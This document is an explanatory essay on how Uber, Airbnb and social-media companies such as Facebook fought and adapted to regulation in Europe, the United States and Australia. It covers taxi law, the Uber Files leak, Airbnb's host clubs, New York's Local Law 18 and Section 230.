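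In Sweden, the argument over Uber was about tax. The country had abolished limits on taxi numbers and fares in 1990, and most taxi brands already relied on separate companies that owned the cars and employed the drivers. One civil servant described Uber as "just another operator", and a manager at Stockholm's oldest taxi company said it would be good for the market.

However, Uber's system bypassed the taximeter, which normally recorded a Swedish driver's earnings for the tax office. Uber passengers paid through the app, and the money went to Uber's European headquarters in the Netherlands before most of it came back to the driver. The Swedish authorities had no record of these payments. Drivers carried a taximeter, as the law required, but they typically set it to the minimum fare of 90 kronor however far they drove.

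In Sweden, taxi companies, unions and the tax agency could all object to this. Swedish benefits such as healthcare do not depend on having an employer, so Swedish unions worried less than American ones about whether drivers were employees and more about who would pay for the welfare state. Undercover operations led to the conviction of 21 Uber drivers. Uber closed UberPop in May 2016, but a government commission proposed letting its licensed service continue with new equipment that would report fares to the tax office. Of the three countries, Sweden came closest to a rule that dealt with a specific harm without restricting the rest of the business.

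Newspaper articles can show what people argued about, but they can't establish whether those arguments decided the result. German politicians may have condemned Uber as a lawbreaker partly because the courts had already ruled against it. The evidence on speed is more persuasive because in Germany the injunctions clearly came before Uber had many users. In a 2019 lecture reported by the South African research institute STIAS, Thelen said governments had to act quickly or win consumers over, as "no politician wants to be the one to take away consumer accessibility".

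London was a test of that claim in 2017, when the city's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence. Uber was already popular, and its petition gathered 500,000 signatures within hours, Thelen notes. The authority didn't back down, but Uber could keep operating while it appealed. In June 2018 a magistrates' court gave Uber a 15-month licence after the company changed how it was run. The authority refused a longer licence in 2019, and Uber won in court again in 2020. Its users may have made a lasting ban politically difficult, but Uber still had to convince a judge that it had reformed.

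### What the Uber Files revealed

In July 2022, journalists published stories based on more than 124,000 of Uber's internal emails, messages and documents from 2013 to 2017. Mark MacGann, formerly one of Uber's chief lobbyists, came forward as the source. He summed up the company's approach as "Don't ask for permission, just launch, hustle", according to The New York Review of Books' *Inside Uber's Political Machine*.

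The leak showed how much access Uber had to politicians while it was losing in court. *About the Uber Files investigation*, a summary by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports more than 100 meetings between Uber executives and public officials from 2014 to 2016. Twelve were with representatives of the European Commission and had not been publicly disclosed. Uber and an advisory firm listed more than 1,850 officials, former officials, think tanks and citizens' groups that they hoped to influence.

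Other documents described how Uber hid from inspectors. As in the United States, it gave some officials a fake version of its app, this time with cars that never arrived. In Denmark it made the app stop working near police stations. When the authorities raided Uber's offices, executives also used a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's servers so that investigators could not collect evidence. They did this in at least six countries, according to ICIJ's *The Uber Files* (2022). Kalanick personally ordered its use during a raid in Amsterdam.

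Some messages were about how attacks on Uber drivers could win the company public sympathy. Kalanick told executives that "violence guarantees success", according to the Guardian's main story, which Portside republished as *Uber Broke Laws, Duped Police and Secretly Lobbied Governments, Leak Reveals*. His spokesperson said he had never suggested taking advantage of violence at the expense of drivers' safety, or authorised anything that would obstruct justice.

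The files also make Uber's offers to help with tax look less generous. For example, it had offered to teach Swedish drivers how to pay their taxes. ICIJ reports that Uber helped authorities collect tax from drivers partly to draw attention away from its own tax bill, which it reduced by sending profits through Bermuda and other offshore jurisdictions.

Uber did not dispute that it had behaved badly. In *Statement on the ICIJ Investigation*, Hazelbaker (2022), its head of public affairs, wrote that the company would not make excuses for its conduct before 2017, and that 90% of its employees had joined since Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick that year. Uber also said it had not used a kill switch against regulators since 2017. Khosrowshahi later told a French parliamentary inquiry that he was not there to defend past mistakes, but in the same session he criticised the European Union's plans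 for platform workers, as ICIJ reported.

A leak like this is better evidence of what Uber tried than of what its lobbying achieved. In France, Emmanuel Macron secretly helped Uber while he was economy minister, and the inquiry criticised him for it in 2023. Uber still had to suspend UberPop there in July 2015, after taxi drivers rioted and police detained two of its managers. The government later made it easier to qualify as a licensed hire-car driver, which helped Uber. Friendly ministers could help with that kind of rule, but they had much less control over prosecutors and judges.

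### Was Uber a technology company or a transport company?

Uber's main legal argument in Europe was that it was a technology company that connected passengers with independent drivers. EU law gives online services strong protection against national restrictions, so if the courts had accepted this argument, member states could have found it hard to apply their taxi laws to UberPop.

Elite Taxi, a taxi drivers' association in Barcelona, sued Uber for unfair competition in 2014. The Spanish judge asked the EU's Court of Justice what kind of service Uber provided. In December 2017, the court accepted that connecting passengers with drivers could in principle be an online service, separate from the journey itself. But it found that Uber had also created a market that would not have existed without it, because amateur drivers and their passengers depended on the app to find each other.

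The court also found that Uber had "decisive influence" over the rides. Uber set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver, had some control over the quality of the cars and the drivers' behaviour, and could exclude drivers who fell short. The court concluded that the app was an integral part of a transport service, so each member state could regulate it as one.

Uber made a related argument against a French law that made it a crime to organise services like UberPop. EU countries must notify the Commission before they adopt certain rules for online services, and Uber objected because France had not done so. In April 2018 the court rejected this argument too, because it had already decided that UberPop was a transport service rather than an online service.

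National courts and governments had already stopped UberPop in most of Western Europe before these rulings, but the rulings closed off a route by which Uber might have used EU law to bring it back. Uber had persuaded US state legislatures to create a new legal category for companies like itself, whereas in Europe it had to persuade judges that it already belonged in a favourable one. The judges looked at how the business actually worked.

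The rulings still let Uber, like any other company, operate if it used licensed drivers and followed local rules, and it increasingly did so. It introduced its licensed UberX service in the Netherlands two months before closing UberPop. When Thelen was writing, Uber had only limited services in Berlin and Munich, but it has since spread to many other German cities by working with licensed hire-car firms. It left Denmark in 2017 and returned in 2025 through a partnership with a Danish taxi company. By 2022 Uber was regulated in more than 10,000 cities, according to Hazelbaker.

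### From taxi law to employment law

Licensing did not settle what Uber owed its drivers. In Britain, Uber had always used licensed private-hire drivers, so UberPop was never the issue. Two of them, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, argued that they were "workers", a category in British law between employees and the self-employed. Workers are entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday but not to protection against unfair dismissal.

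Uber stated in its contracts that drivers worked for themselves and that it acted only as their booking agent. The drivers won at an employment tribunal in 2016, and Uber lost every appeal, ending with a unanimous UK Supreme Court ruling in February 2021.

The court began with the purpose of employment law, which is to protect people who have little power to negotiate. If the written contract decided the matter, it reasoned, an employer could remove those protections simply by drafting the contract carefully. It therefore looked at how Uber treated drivers in practice:

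- Uber set the fares and the terms of the contract, and drivers had no say in either.
- It penalised drivers who turned down too many trips while they were logged in.
- It used passengers' ratings to manage drivers and could remove those with low scores.
- It kept communication between drivers and passengers to a minimum, so that drivers could not build up their own customers.

The judges also held that drivers were working whenever they were logged in, within their licensed area and willing to take trips, even if they had no passenger. The following month Uber promised the minimum wage, holiday pay and pensions to more than 70,000 British drivers. But it counted time towards the minimum wage only from when a driver accepted a trip, which left out time spent waiting for one.

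Some of the same facts had weakened Uber's argument in the Elite Taxi case that it was merely an intermediary. Uber controlled the fares and removed bad drivers, which was partly why passengers trusted the service.

The EU addressed the employment question in its Platform Work Directive, which each member state must write into national law. After nearly three years of negotiation, national governments approved it in October 2024 with only Germany abstaining, as Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) recounts. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Commission first proposed a common list of five criteria, any two of which would have triggered the presumption, but the final version leaves the details to each country.

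The directive also requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, and it allows only a human to decide to suspend or dismiss someone. It applies well beyond ride-hailing. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, in jobs including cleaning, care and translation, and the Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of them as self-employed.

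Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász 2026) on the Hungarian news site 444. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the requirements. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová 2026) reports that the Czech government expected the main parts of its new law to take effect in January 2027.

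The larger countries were further behind. France's labour minister had already said the country would miss the deadline. Germany had not published a draft by late September, when the chamber representing its state governments asked for a bill (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Unions warned that some countries planned to use the new law to weaken existing protections (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026).

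The Commission can take countries to court for implementing the directive late, but the fines are small for a national government. Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay in protecting whistle-blowers. For now, most drivers have much less protection than the directive requires.

Platforms can still face heavy penalties under existing laws. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers, although the Netherlands had not yet adopted the directive. The fine was far larger than those Uber once paid for its UberPop drivers.

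### Australia: legal first, expensive later

Uber's Australian campaign looked much more like its American one. In 2014 it began offering rides with unlicensed drivers in several cities, and it kept going when state inspectors fined the drivers. The Australian Capital Territory legalised the service in October 2015 and New South Wales followed in December. The other states and the Northern Territory had done the same by 2018. Drivers needed background checks and some form of state approval, but they could use their own cars without buying a taxi licence.

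One of those licences had once cost about A$400,000 in Sydney, and many owners had borrowed to buy one or were relying on it for their retirement. State governments offered the owners compensation. New South Wales at first paid A$20,000 per licence, for up to two licences, and later added A$150,000 for each one in Sydney. Victoria paid A$100,000 for an owner's first licence and A$50,000 for each of the next three. Both states raised money through a levy of about A$1 on each taxi and Uber trip, so passengers probably bore much of the cost.

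More than 8,000 taxi and hire-car drivers, operators and licence owners also joined a class action that the law firm Maurice Blackburn filed against Uber in Victoria in 2019. They argued that Uber had conspired to harm them by unlawful means, because it knowingly competed with them using unlicensed drivers and cars. The later change in the law did not excuse Uber's earlier conduct. In March 2024, just before the trial, Uber agreed to pay A$271.8 million to settle the case.

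That averages at most about A$34,000 per claimant, before lawyers and the firm that funded the case took their share. Uber paid roughly US$178 million in total, or half a percent of its 2023 revenue. A company deciding in 2014 whether to launch illegally would probably have gone ahead even if it had known it would have to pay that much.

Australian courts gave gig workers less help than British courts did. In 2022 Australia's High Court ruled that a comprehensive written contract should normally decide whether someone is an employee. Later that year the national workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, considered the case of Diego Franco, a courier for the food-delivery company Deliveroo. It indicated that it would have found him to be an employee if it could have looked at how he actually worked, but the High Court's ruling required it to treat him as a contractor.

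Parliament responded in February 2024 with a law that created a category of "employee-like" workers. It covers people who work through a digital platform and have little bargaining power, have little control over how they do the work, or earn no more than comparable employees. Since August 2024 the Fair Work Commission has been able to set minimum standards for them, including minimum pay, but it cannot reclassify them as employees or set overtime rates. Since February 2025 these workers have also been able to challenge a platform that unfairly removes them from its app.

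By then Uber had stopped opposing this kind of regulation outright. In 2022 it and the Transport Workers' Union signed a statement of principles supporting minimum standards. In November 2025 Uber Eats and DoorDash agreed with the union to ask the commission for a minimum rate of A$31.30 an hour for food couriers, starting in July 2026. The couriers would remain contractors under the deal, as California's drivers did under Proposition 22.

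## Why did cities and governments turn against short-let platforms?

Cities turned against Airbnb mainly because residents blamed short lets for taking homes off the rental market, and because the company made existing limits hard to enforce. Airbnb campaigned about as hard as Uber did, but its customers were less useful as political allies because guests, unlike most Uber riders, don't vote in the city where they use the service. The company therefore relied on its hosts, a small minority everywhere, against tenants, neighbours and the hotel industry.

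Airbnb still had some success in American states. In 2016, for example, Arizona stopped its cities from banning short lets, much as other states had stopped theirs from regulating Uber. But in San Francisco and New York, Airbnb won early fights and later lost.

### Host clubs

Airbnb's most distinctive political tool was the host club, a local group of hosts who campaigned for the rules the company wanted. Airbnb called these clubs independent and "host-led". Yates (2021), in *The Airbnb 'Movement' for Deregulation*, tested that description by interviewing 21 former Airbnb policy staff, who had worked in 14 countries. Most had been community organisers, whose job was to set up the clubs and get hosts to hearings.

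Organisers typically began by phoning every host in a city. They wanted people with a single property and a sympathetic story, such as a struggling artist or someone who had lost a job. They avoided hosts with many listings, and one organiser said, "My mission was actually to keep them away".

Some organisers used what they called the "three date" model. They took a host to lunch, then met again at the host's home or a nearby café and asked about money worries and the hardest things the person had been through. They first asked hosts to sign a petition, and later to speak at a public hearing. Airbnb's staff edited the hosts' stories, ran rehearsals, paid for buses to the state capital and joined the protests. When one organiser turned up in an Airbnb T-shirt, her colleagues told her to change it.

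The hosts they picked were not typical of the business. In the data Yates cites, only 8% of listings were single rooms let by someone with no other listing, while 59% belonged to people letting several rooms or homes. Airbnb preferred to count hosts and said 90% were individuals, according to Skift's *Online Travel This Week* (2021). Both figures could be right, since a small number of hosts had a large share of the listings.

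Even these carefully chosen hosts didn't always want what Airbnb wanted. Many disliked professional landlords and supported tougher rules for them. At one council meeting, a speaker brought by a club complained about "these people who own fifteen properties". Staff saw such moments as failures, and one organiser cut off a club that had "flipped".

Wen and colleagues could only suspect that Uber's users had added their own demands to its petitions. Yates's interviews show that Airbnb hosts did something similar and that the company coached them not to. The interviews can't show how common this was, and former employees willing to talk to a critical researcher may not be representative. In a reply published by The Conversation, Airbnb pointed out that it had announced the host clubs itself.

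### Proposition F in San Francisco

San Francisco legalised short lets in 2014, under a law that Airbnb helped shape. Hosts could let a home for up to 90 nights a year while they were away. They had to register with the city, but most never did. In November 2015, housing campaigners put Proposition F on the ballot, which would have cut the limit to 75 nights. It would also have made platforms remove listings that exceeded the limit, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco voters reject Prop F, short-term rental limits* (2015).

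Airbnb spent $8.4 million opposing the measure, Kokalitcheva (2015) reported in Fortune. Supporters raised about $800,000, according to Hamilton and Romney's *Measure To Restrict Airbnb Rentals Loses In San Francisco*. Airbnb hired eleven full-time campaigners who had worked on Barack Obama's election campaigns. By Airbnb's own count, they made 32,000 calls to the city's 6,500 hosts, and several hundred hosts came to protests and hearings. Another 400 workers went door to door, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Airbnb-limiting law defeated in San Francisco*.

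During the campaign, Airbnb put up billboards boasting of the $12 million in hotel taxes it had generated. One suggested that the public library could use some of the money to stay open later. The company apologised and took the billboards down. Voters still rejected the measure, by 55% to 45%.

Chris Lehane, then Airbnb's head of policy and later at OpenAI, compared the political power of the company's users to that of the National Rifle Association. He promised to repeat the San Francisco campaign around the world. But the R Street Institute warned in *Prop F fails, but news not all rosy for Airbnb* that the company still faced a hostile Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature.

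That warning came true within eight months, when the board voted unanimously in June 2016 to fine platforms up to $1,000 a day for each unregistered listing. Airbnb sued, relying partly on a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A judge refused to block the rule, and in 2017 the company settled and agreed to remove unregistered hosts. About half of its San Francisco listings disappeared at the January 2018 deadline. Airbnb had defeated a 75-night limit, but the enforceable 90-night limit it ended up with probably cost it more.

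### What Airbnb offered cities and what it held back

Airbnb also offered to collect hotel taxes from guests and pass them on. This gave cities money they had struggled to collect from individual hosts and made the company look like a responsible taxpayer. But many of the agreements let Airbnb pay a lump sum without revealing hosts' names or addresses, so officials could not use the tax records to find illegal lets. Dan Bucks, a former state tax official, criticised these terms in a 2017 report for the American hotel industry's trade association.

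Airbnb was similarly selective with data. In December 2015 it invited people to its New York office to inspect figures on its listings in the city, which suggested that few hosts were letting several entire homes. Two independent researchers, Murray Cox and Tom Slee, found that it had removed more than 1,000 entire-home listings shortly before it collected the data. Airbnb later acknowledged to state legislators that it had removed about 1,500 listings. It said they belonged to commercial operators who did not fit its vision for the city, but it hadn't mentioned the removals when it released the figures.

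Cities could do little about short lets when platforms withheld data. Chicago allowed short lets but required registration and added a tax. *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation* (Jin, Wagman and Zhong, 2024) compared Chicago with three other cities and found that active Airbnb listings fell by 16.4% in two years. The effect was statistically significant only after platforms began giving the city detailed data.

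### New York, from state law to Local Law 18

New York restricted short lets long before Airbnb existed. Since the late 1960s the city has allowed home stays of under 30 days only for up to two guests, who must share the home with a permanent occupant, according to the NYC Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host* (2026). In 2010 the state legislature banned most short lets in apartment buildings unless the resident was present, mainly to stop landlords turning flats into illegal hotels. In 2014 the state's attorney general concluded that 72% of the private short lets he examined on Airbnb appeared to break the law.

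For years, Airbnb and New York fought over who should enforce the rules on short lets. In 2016 the state made it illegal to advertise a prohibited let. Airbnb sued the day the governor signed the law, and dropped its case against the city once officials agreed to fine hosts and not the company. In 2018 the city council ordered platforms to hand over monthly data on their hosts. Airbnb sued again and persuaded a federal judge that the demand probably violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The two sides agreed on a narrower version in 2020. The city estimated that as many as 18,000 homes were being used as illegal short lets by 2018.

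Local Law 18, which the city adopted in January 2022, avoided most of this. Hosts must register with the city and show that they live in the home. Since September 2023, platforms have had to check each host's registration and may not process bookings for unregistered hosts (NYC Office of Special Enforcement, *Registration Law*). The city could therefore rely on a handful of companies to turn those hosts away instead of catching thousands of them one by one. Airbnb sued again, and a judge dismissed the case a month before enforcement began.

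Estimates of how far short-term listings fell in New York differ because they include different kinds of listing. Business Insider reported more than 22,000 in August 2023. *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?*, a 2026 analysis on a data blog, reported a fall from almost 13,000 to about 1,600. Airbnb's *New report finds NYC's short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs* put the drop at about 92%. The number of registered hosts has since grown slowly, passing 3,500 in 2026.

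### Did rents fall?

The continued rise in New York rents, which Airbnb often cites, proves little about the law, since rents might have risen faster without it. The data blog made a better comparison. Within each borough, it checked whether asking rents in neighbourhoods that had many short lets before the ban diverged afterwards from rents in those that had few. It estimated that the law saved a typical renter $52 a year, with a range from a $71 loss to a $175 saving. For someone paying $3,500 a month, even a $175 saving is less than half a percent of a year's rent.

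This method would miss a benefit spread evenly across the city, though a large one is unlikely because short lets made up only 0.59% of the rental stock. If every banned listing had become an ordinary rental, the gain would have equalled about five months of normal construction. But by January 2024, 42% of them had switched to stays of at least 30 nights, which remain legal and often go to visitors. The result was similar in Santa Monica, California, where rules reduced entire-home listings by 60%, but Chaves Fonseca, in *Short-Term Rentals and Residential Rents*, found no evidence of an effect on rents.

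New York's law was therefore very effective at stopping illegal lets but seems to have done little for most tenants. It also affected some people who were not its obvious targets. The neighbourhood with the most short lets for its size was Cambria Heights in Queens, where many owners had been letting spare floors to travellers using the nearby airport. In the poorest fifth of postcodes, a lost listing had been worth almost six months of the typical local income, compared with about two months in the richest fifth.

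Stein, Mironova and colleagues (2025) defend the law in *Homes, Not Hotels*. They argue that loosening it so that such owners could offer lets without a host present would push up the price of one- and two-family houses, because buyers would bid for the rental income.

The city has so far refused to make exceptions. In March 2026 it rejected Airbnb's request for a two-month pause during the football World Cup. On 30 November Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, asked the city to let hosts offer their main homes where their leases allow it, and said he would love to meet the mayor, Zohran Mamdani. City Hall replied that it was not seeking changes, according to EconoTimes' *NYC Keeps Short-Term-Rental Rules as Chesky Seeks Primary-Home Rentals* (2026).

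### Bradley Tusk's criticism

Bradley Tusk, who advised Uber in New York, thought Airbnb had brought much of the backlash on itself. In Business Insider's *Airbnb is a 'cautionary tale' on how not to work with governments*, from about 2016, he said the company had not taken regulation seriously enough and had then moved too slowly. He argued that if it had made a deal with New York years earlier, hotels and housing campaigners would not have had time to form a coalition against it. He also thought Airbnb had harder opponents than his own clients, who faced casinos and taxi-medallion owners. Those groups were easy to dislike, he said, but "affordable housing advocates are kind of likable".

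Tusk made his living advising start-ups on this kind of fight, so he stood to gain if people believed that better political advice would have saved Airbnb. New York capped Uber's growth two years later despite his help. He was right that Airbnb's position in New York and San Francisco was almost impossible to fix, but he was too pessimistic in doubting the company's $30 billion valuation. Airbnb was worth around $75 billion soon after it went public in December 2020.

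### Why Airbnb won one case in Europe and cities won the next

Airbnb did better than Uber at the EU's Court of Justice. A French association of hotels and other professional hosts had complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without the licence French law required. In *Airbnb Ireland* (December 2019), the court had to decide whether Airbnb was an online service or, like Uber, part of the business it arranged.

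The court applied the same reasoning as in the Elite Taxi case and reached the opposite result. Unlike Uber's amateur drivers, property owners could already find customers without the app, through estate agents, classified advertisements and other websites, and they chose their own prices. The court concluded that Airbnb lacked decisive influence over the accommodation. Airbnb was therefore an online service based in Ireland, and other EU countries could restrict it only under narrow conditions. France had not notified the Commission of its licensing rule, so it could not enforce the rule against Airbnb.

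In *Cali Apartments*, decided in September 2020, two owners whom Paris had pursued for letting studios without permission argued that the city's restrictions broke EU rules on the freedom to provide services. Paris required owners to get permission before repeatedly letting a home to short-term visitors if it was not their main residence, and could make them convert commercial space into housing to compensate.

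The court sided with Paris in principle. It held that a shortage of long-term housing justified requiring permission, and that the French scheme was suitably limited because it covered only short-term letting in places with that shortage. It also reasoned that checking flats only afterwards would have been less effective, because owners could have kept letting until inspectors caught them. It left French judges to decide whether the compensation requirement was proportionate.

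These rulings were compatible, but they left cities in an awkward position. A city could restrict the flats but had much less power over the company that knew where they were. Some national laws filled part of the gap. In 2021, for example, a French court fined Airbnb more than €8 million for advertising about 1,000 Paris homes without registration numbers.

### The EU's data rules

The EU gave authorities a more general solution in Regulation 2024/1028, which has applied since 20 May 2026. A country or city that requires hosts to register must offer online registration and give each property a number. Platforms must display the number, carry out random checks and, usually once a month, report each property's address, nights booked and number of guests. If a number is invalid, the authorities can order platforms to remove the listing.

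The regulation gives cities the information they need to enforce any local rules they have, provided those rules comply with EU law. It does not limit short lets or require any city to do so. Airbnb supported the regulation because one reporting system is cheaper than dozens. After years of withholding host data, the company accepted a duty to supply it across the EU.

### Barcelona

Barcelona was one of Airbnb's first political battlegrounds. The number of licensed tourist flats there quadrupled between 2010 and 2014, and average rents rose by more than half between 2013 and 2018. In 2015 voters elected Ada Colau, a former housing activist, as mayor. The city fined Airbnb €600,000 in 2016 for continuing to advertise unlicensed flats. According to Yates, the local host association campaigned with petitions, meetings and protests. Yates also cites an open letter pasted up around the city that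 urged hosts to flood the town hall with false reports of illegal lets.

Colau's successor, Jaume Collboni, announced in June 2024 that the city would not renew any tourist-flat licence after November 2028. He relied on a 2023 Catalan law that gave existing licences five more years in areas short of housing. Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the law in March 2025.

Collboni has reaffirmed the plan, though the city could grant extensions in exceptional cases. The plan now covers about 10,600 licences, according to El Folio's *Barcelona prevé eliminar sus 10.600 pisos turísticos en 2028* (2026). An earlier count in Barna News' *Barcelona's Legal Tourist Flats End by 2028* (2026) was 10,101.

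In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a law on affordable housing, and both sides said it helped them. Apartur, which represents tourist-flat owners, argued that it would make authorities meet demanding conditions before restricting short lets (idealista/news, *Apartur afirma que la norma europea "cuestiona" eliminar pisos turísticos en Barcelona*, 2026). Collboni said it supported his plan (Tot Barcelona, *Collboni es reafirma*, 2026). Barcelona has a municipal election in May 2027, and a new mayor could change the plan before any licence expires.

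Barcelona's policy may do more to lower rents than New York's has, because its short lets were more concentrated. The economist Miquel-Àngel Garcia-López and colleagues estimated in 2020 that Airbnb had raised rents in Barcelona by about 2% in an average neighbourhood and 7% in those with the most Airbnb activity. But the plan targets licensed owners. Unlicensed lets were already illegal, and some owners who lose their licences may keep letting illegally unless the city enforces the rules well.

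### Australia's night caps and levy

Australian states took a milder approach. Since November 2021, New South Wales has capped lets without a host present at 180 nights a year in Greater Sydney and some other areas. Bookings of 21 days or more do not count towards the cap. In September 2024 the state lowered the cap to 60 nights in most of Byron Shire, a coastal area where many workers could not find homes.

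A 180-night cap still lets an owner rent out a flat every weekend and throughout the summer. In February 2021, only about a third of Sydney's Airbnb listings were available for more than 90 nights a year, so the cap probably didn't affect most hosts. The state also set the rules centrally, so councils couldn't impose stricter ones without its approval.

Victoria chose a tax, and since January 2025 it has charged 7.5% of the total booking price, including cleaning fees, on stays of less than 28 days. This adds A$15 to a booking of A$200 if the host passes on the full amount. The levy does not apply to hotels or to people letting their main home, and the money goes towards social and affordable housing. Airbnb got the kind of rule it preferred, but at a higher rate than the 3% to 5% it had said it could accept.

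### Would housing shortages have brought these rules anyway?

Airbnb says cities are blaming it for a housing problem they created by building too little. Chesky has said that housing problems are bigger than Airbnb (Guarneros Olmos, 2026, *Brian Chesky*). The evidence that bans lower rents is weak, which supports his economic argument. Politicians may like these rules because banning short lets is much quicker than building homes.

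Amsterdam is the strongest evidence that Airbnb's conduct made little difference. In 2014 the company agreed to collect tourist tax there, and from 2017 it automatically blocked hosts who reached the city's limit of 60 nights a year. This was the sort of early cooperation that Tusk recommended, but the city still cut the limit to 30 nights in 2019.

Hotels also had reasons to want strict rules. The Washington Examiner's *How NYC hotels use regulations to block Airbnb competition*, an opinion piece hostile to Local Law 18, notes that the city's hotel association published a study in 2015 blaming short lets for about $2 billion in lost revenue. The industry would probably have lobbied against the platforms even if they had been less confrontational.

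Housing pressure and hotel lobbying help explain why cities wanted limits, but they don't explain the form of those limits as well. San Francisco began with a permissive law, and New York spent years trying to fine individual hosts. Both cities made platforms responsible only after it was clear that hosts were ignoring the rules and that Airbnb would keep their listings up. If Airbnb had shared addresses and removed illegal listings in 2014, it would probably still have faced caps on rental nights in expensive cities, but New York would have had less reason to make every host register before taking bookings.

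## How did social-media companies go from light rules to age bans and large fines?

Social-media companies such as Facebook and YouTube grew under laws from 1996 and 2000 that shielded them from most lawsuits over their users' posts. Their main political aim was to keep that protection, whereas Uber and Airbnb had to change rules that stood in their way. The social-media companies have kept much of their protection, but since 2022 the EU and Britain have imposed new duties on them, Australia has banned under-16s from holding accounts, and American states have found ways to sue over the companies' own conduct. In 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay up to $17 billion to end one group of cases, and a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in another.

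### Section 230 and the e-Commerce Directive

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of something another person posted. Someone defamed in a letter printed by a newspaper can sue the newspaper, but someone defamed in a Facebook post can generally sue only the author, even if Facebook knew about the post and left it up. The law also lets sites remove material in good faith without becoming liable for what remains. Congress wanted this protection because a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's message in 1995, partly on the grounds that Prodigy moderated its boards.

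Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes and copyright, and it doesn't cover what a company itself says.

The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 gives companies less protection. A company that hosts users' posts is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but must act quickly once it finds out. Governments cannot order it to monitor everything its users post. An online service also answers mainly to the country where it is established, which for Facebook was Ireland. Airbnb used the same principle against France.

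A company with this kind of protection only needs new bills to fail, and in Congress most of them did. Congress made only one substantial cut to Section 230, in a 2018 law on sex trafficking. Facebook supported that bill, while many other technology companies and civil-liberties groups opposed it.

### Facebook asks for new rules

Facebook began asking for regulation after serious problems in 2018 and 2019. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. In March 2019 a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, used Facebook to broadcast his attack on a mosque. Two weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in the Washington Post that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. In later advertisements, the company called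 for "updated internet regulations" and noted that Congress had last passed a major internet law 25 years earlier.

Facebook's detailed proposals were milder than its advertisements. In a 2020 policy paper, Facebook proposed that regulators judge a platform's systems for handling harmful content instead of its decisions about individual posts. In March 2021, Zuckerberg told Congress that large platforms should keep Section 230's protection only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing illegal material. An outside body would define "adequate", and a platform that met the standard would not be liable if its systems missed a particular post.

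Facebook already had about 35,000 people working on safety and security, so it could probably have met such a standard more easily than its smaller rivals. Zuckerberg did say the requirements should depend on a platform's size. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, dismissed the 2020 proposals as asking too little of the company.

There was still a reasonable argument for them. Nobody can review billions of posts without making mistakes, and the laws the EU and Britain later adopted also focus on systems.

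Facebook was less supportive of regulation in private than in public. Zuckerberg's article praised the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, and said other countries should adopt similar laws. Four weeks earlier, the Observer and Computer Weekly had published internal documents about Facebook's efforts to weaken the GDPR before the EU passed it. The documents described executives courting European politicians and using the prospect of investment to win support. Facebook replied that the documents, which came from a lawsuit, presented only one side of the story.

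Facebook also provided the initial funding for the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose advertisements warned that new competition rules would help China. Viewers could not easily tell who had paid for the advertisements.

A company can consistently want rules on content and oppose rules on competition, but Facebook also resisted laws on the subjects it had said needed attention. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), Meta asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing its limits on personalised feeds for children. Zuckerberg had turned to venue shifting on an international scale that January, when he said he would work with President Trump, whose White House was a friendlier venue, to push back against foreign governments that were going after American companies.

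### What Frances Haugen disclosed

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on election safety at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research and messages before leaving in 2021. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them that September.

The most damaging story was about teenagers and Instagram. In one internal survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it measures what girls thought was affecting them and doesn't cover those who felt fine. Facebook pointed out that on 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about (all except body image), more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

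Facebook's secrecy did more harm to its credibility than the survey itself. In August 2021, two senators asked the company for its research on young people's mental health. Facebook replied with a six-page letter but did not hand over the studies. When the documents came out a month later, its public request for regulation looked rather hollow, because it had withheld information needed to write those regulations.

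Haugen told the Senate in October that changing Section 230 would not be enough and that officials needed to see how Facebook's systems worked. In response, the company questioned how much she knew about the subject but said it agreed with her on one thing, that the internet needed standard rules. Later that month it renamed itself Meta.

The European Commission had proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft of its Online Safety Bill in May 2021, both before Haugen went public. She testified to politicians in London and Brussels and may have helped them resist attempts to weaken the bills. Her effect is clearer in the United States, where the states' investigation of Meta followed the Journal's reports (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

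### Facebook blocks the news in Australia

While Facebook was asking for regulation in Washington, it was fighting a proposed law in Australia by removing part of its service there. The law, called the News Media Bargaining Code, was meant to make large platforms pay publishers for news. Australia's competition regulator had found in 2019 that publishers depended so heavily on Google and Facebook that they had little power to negotiate.

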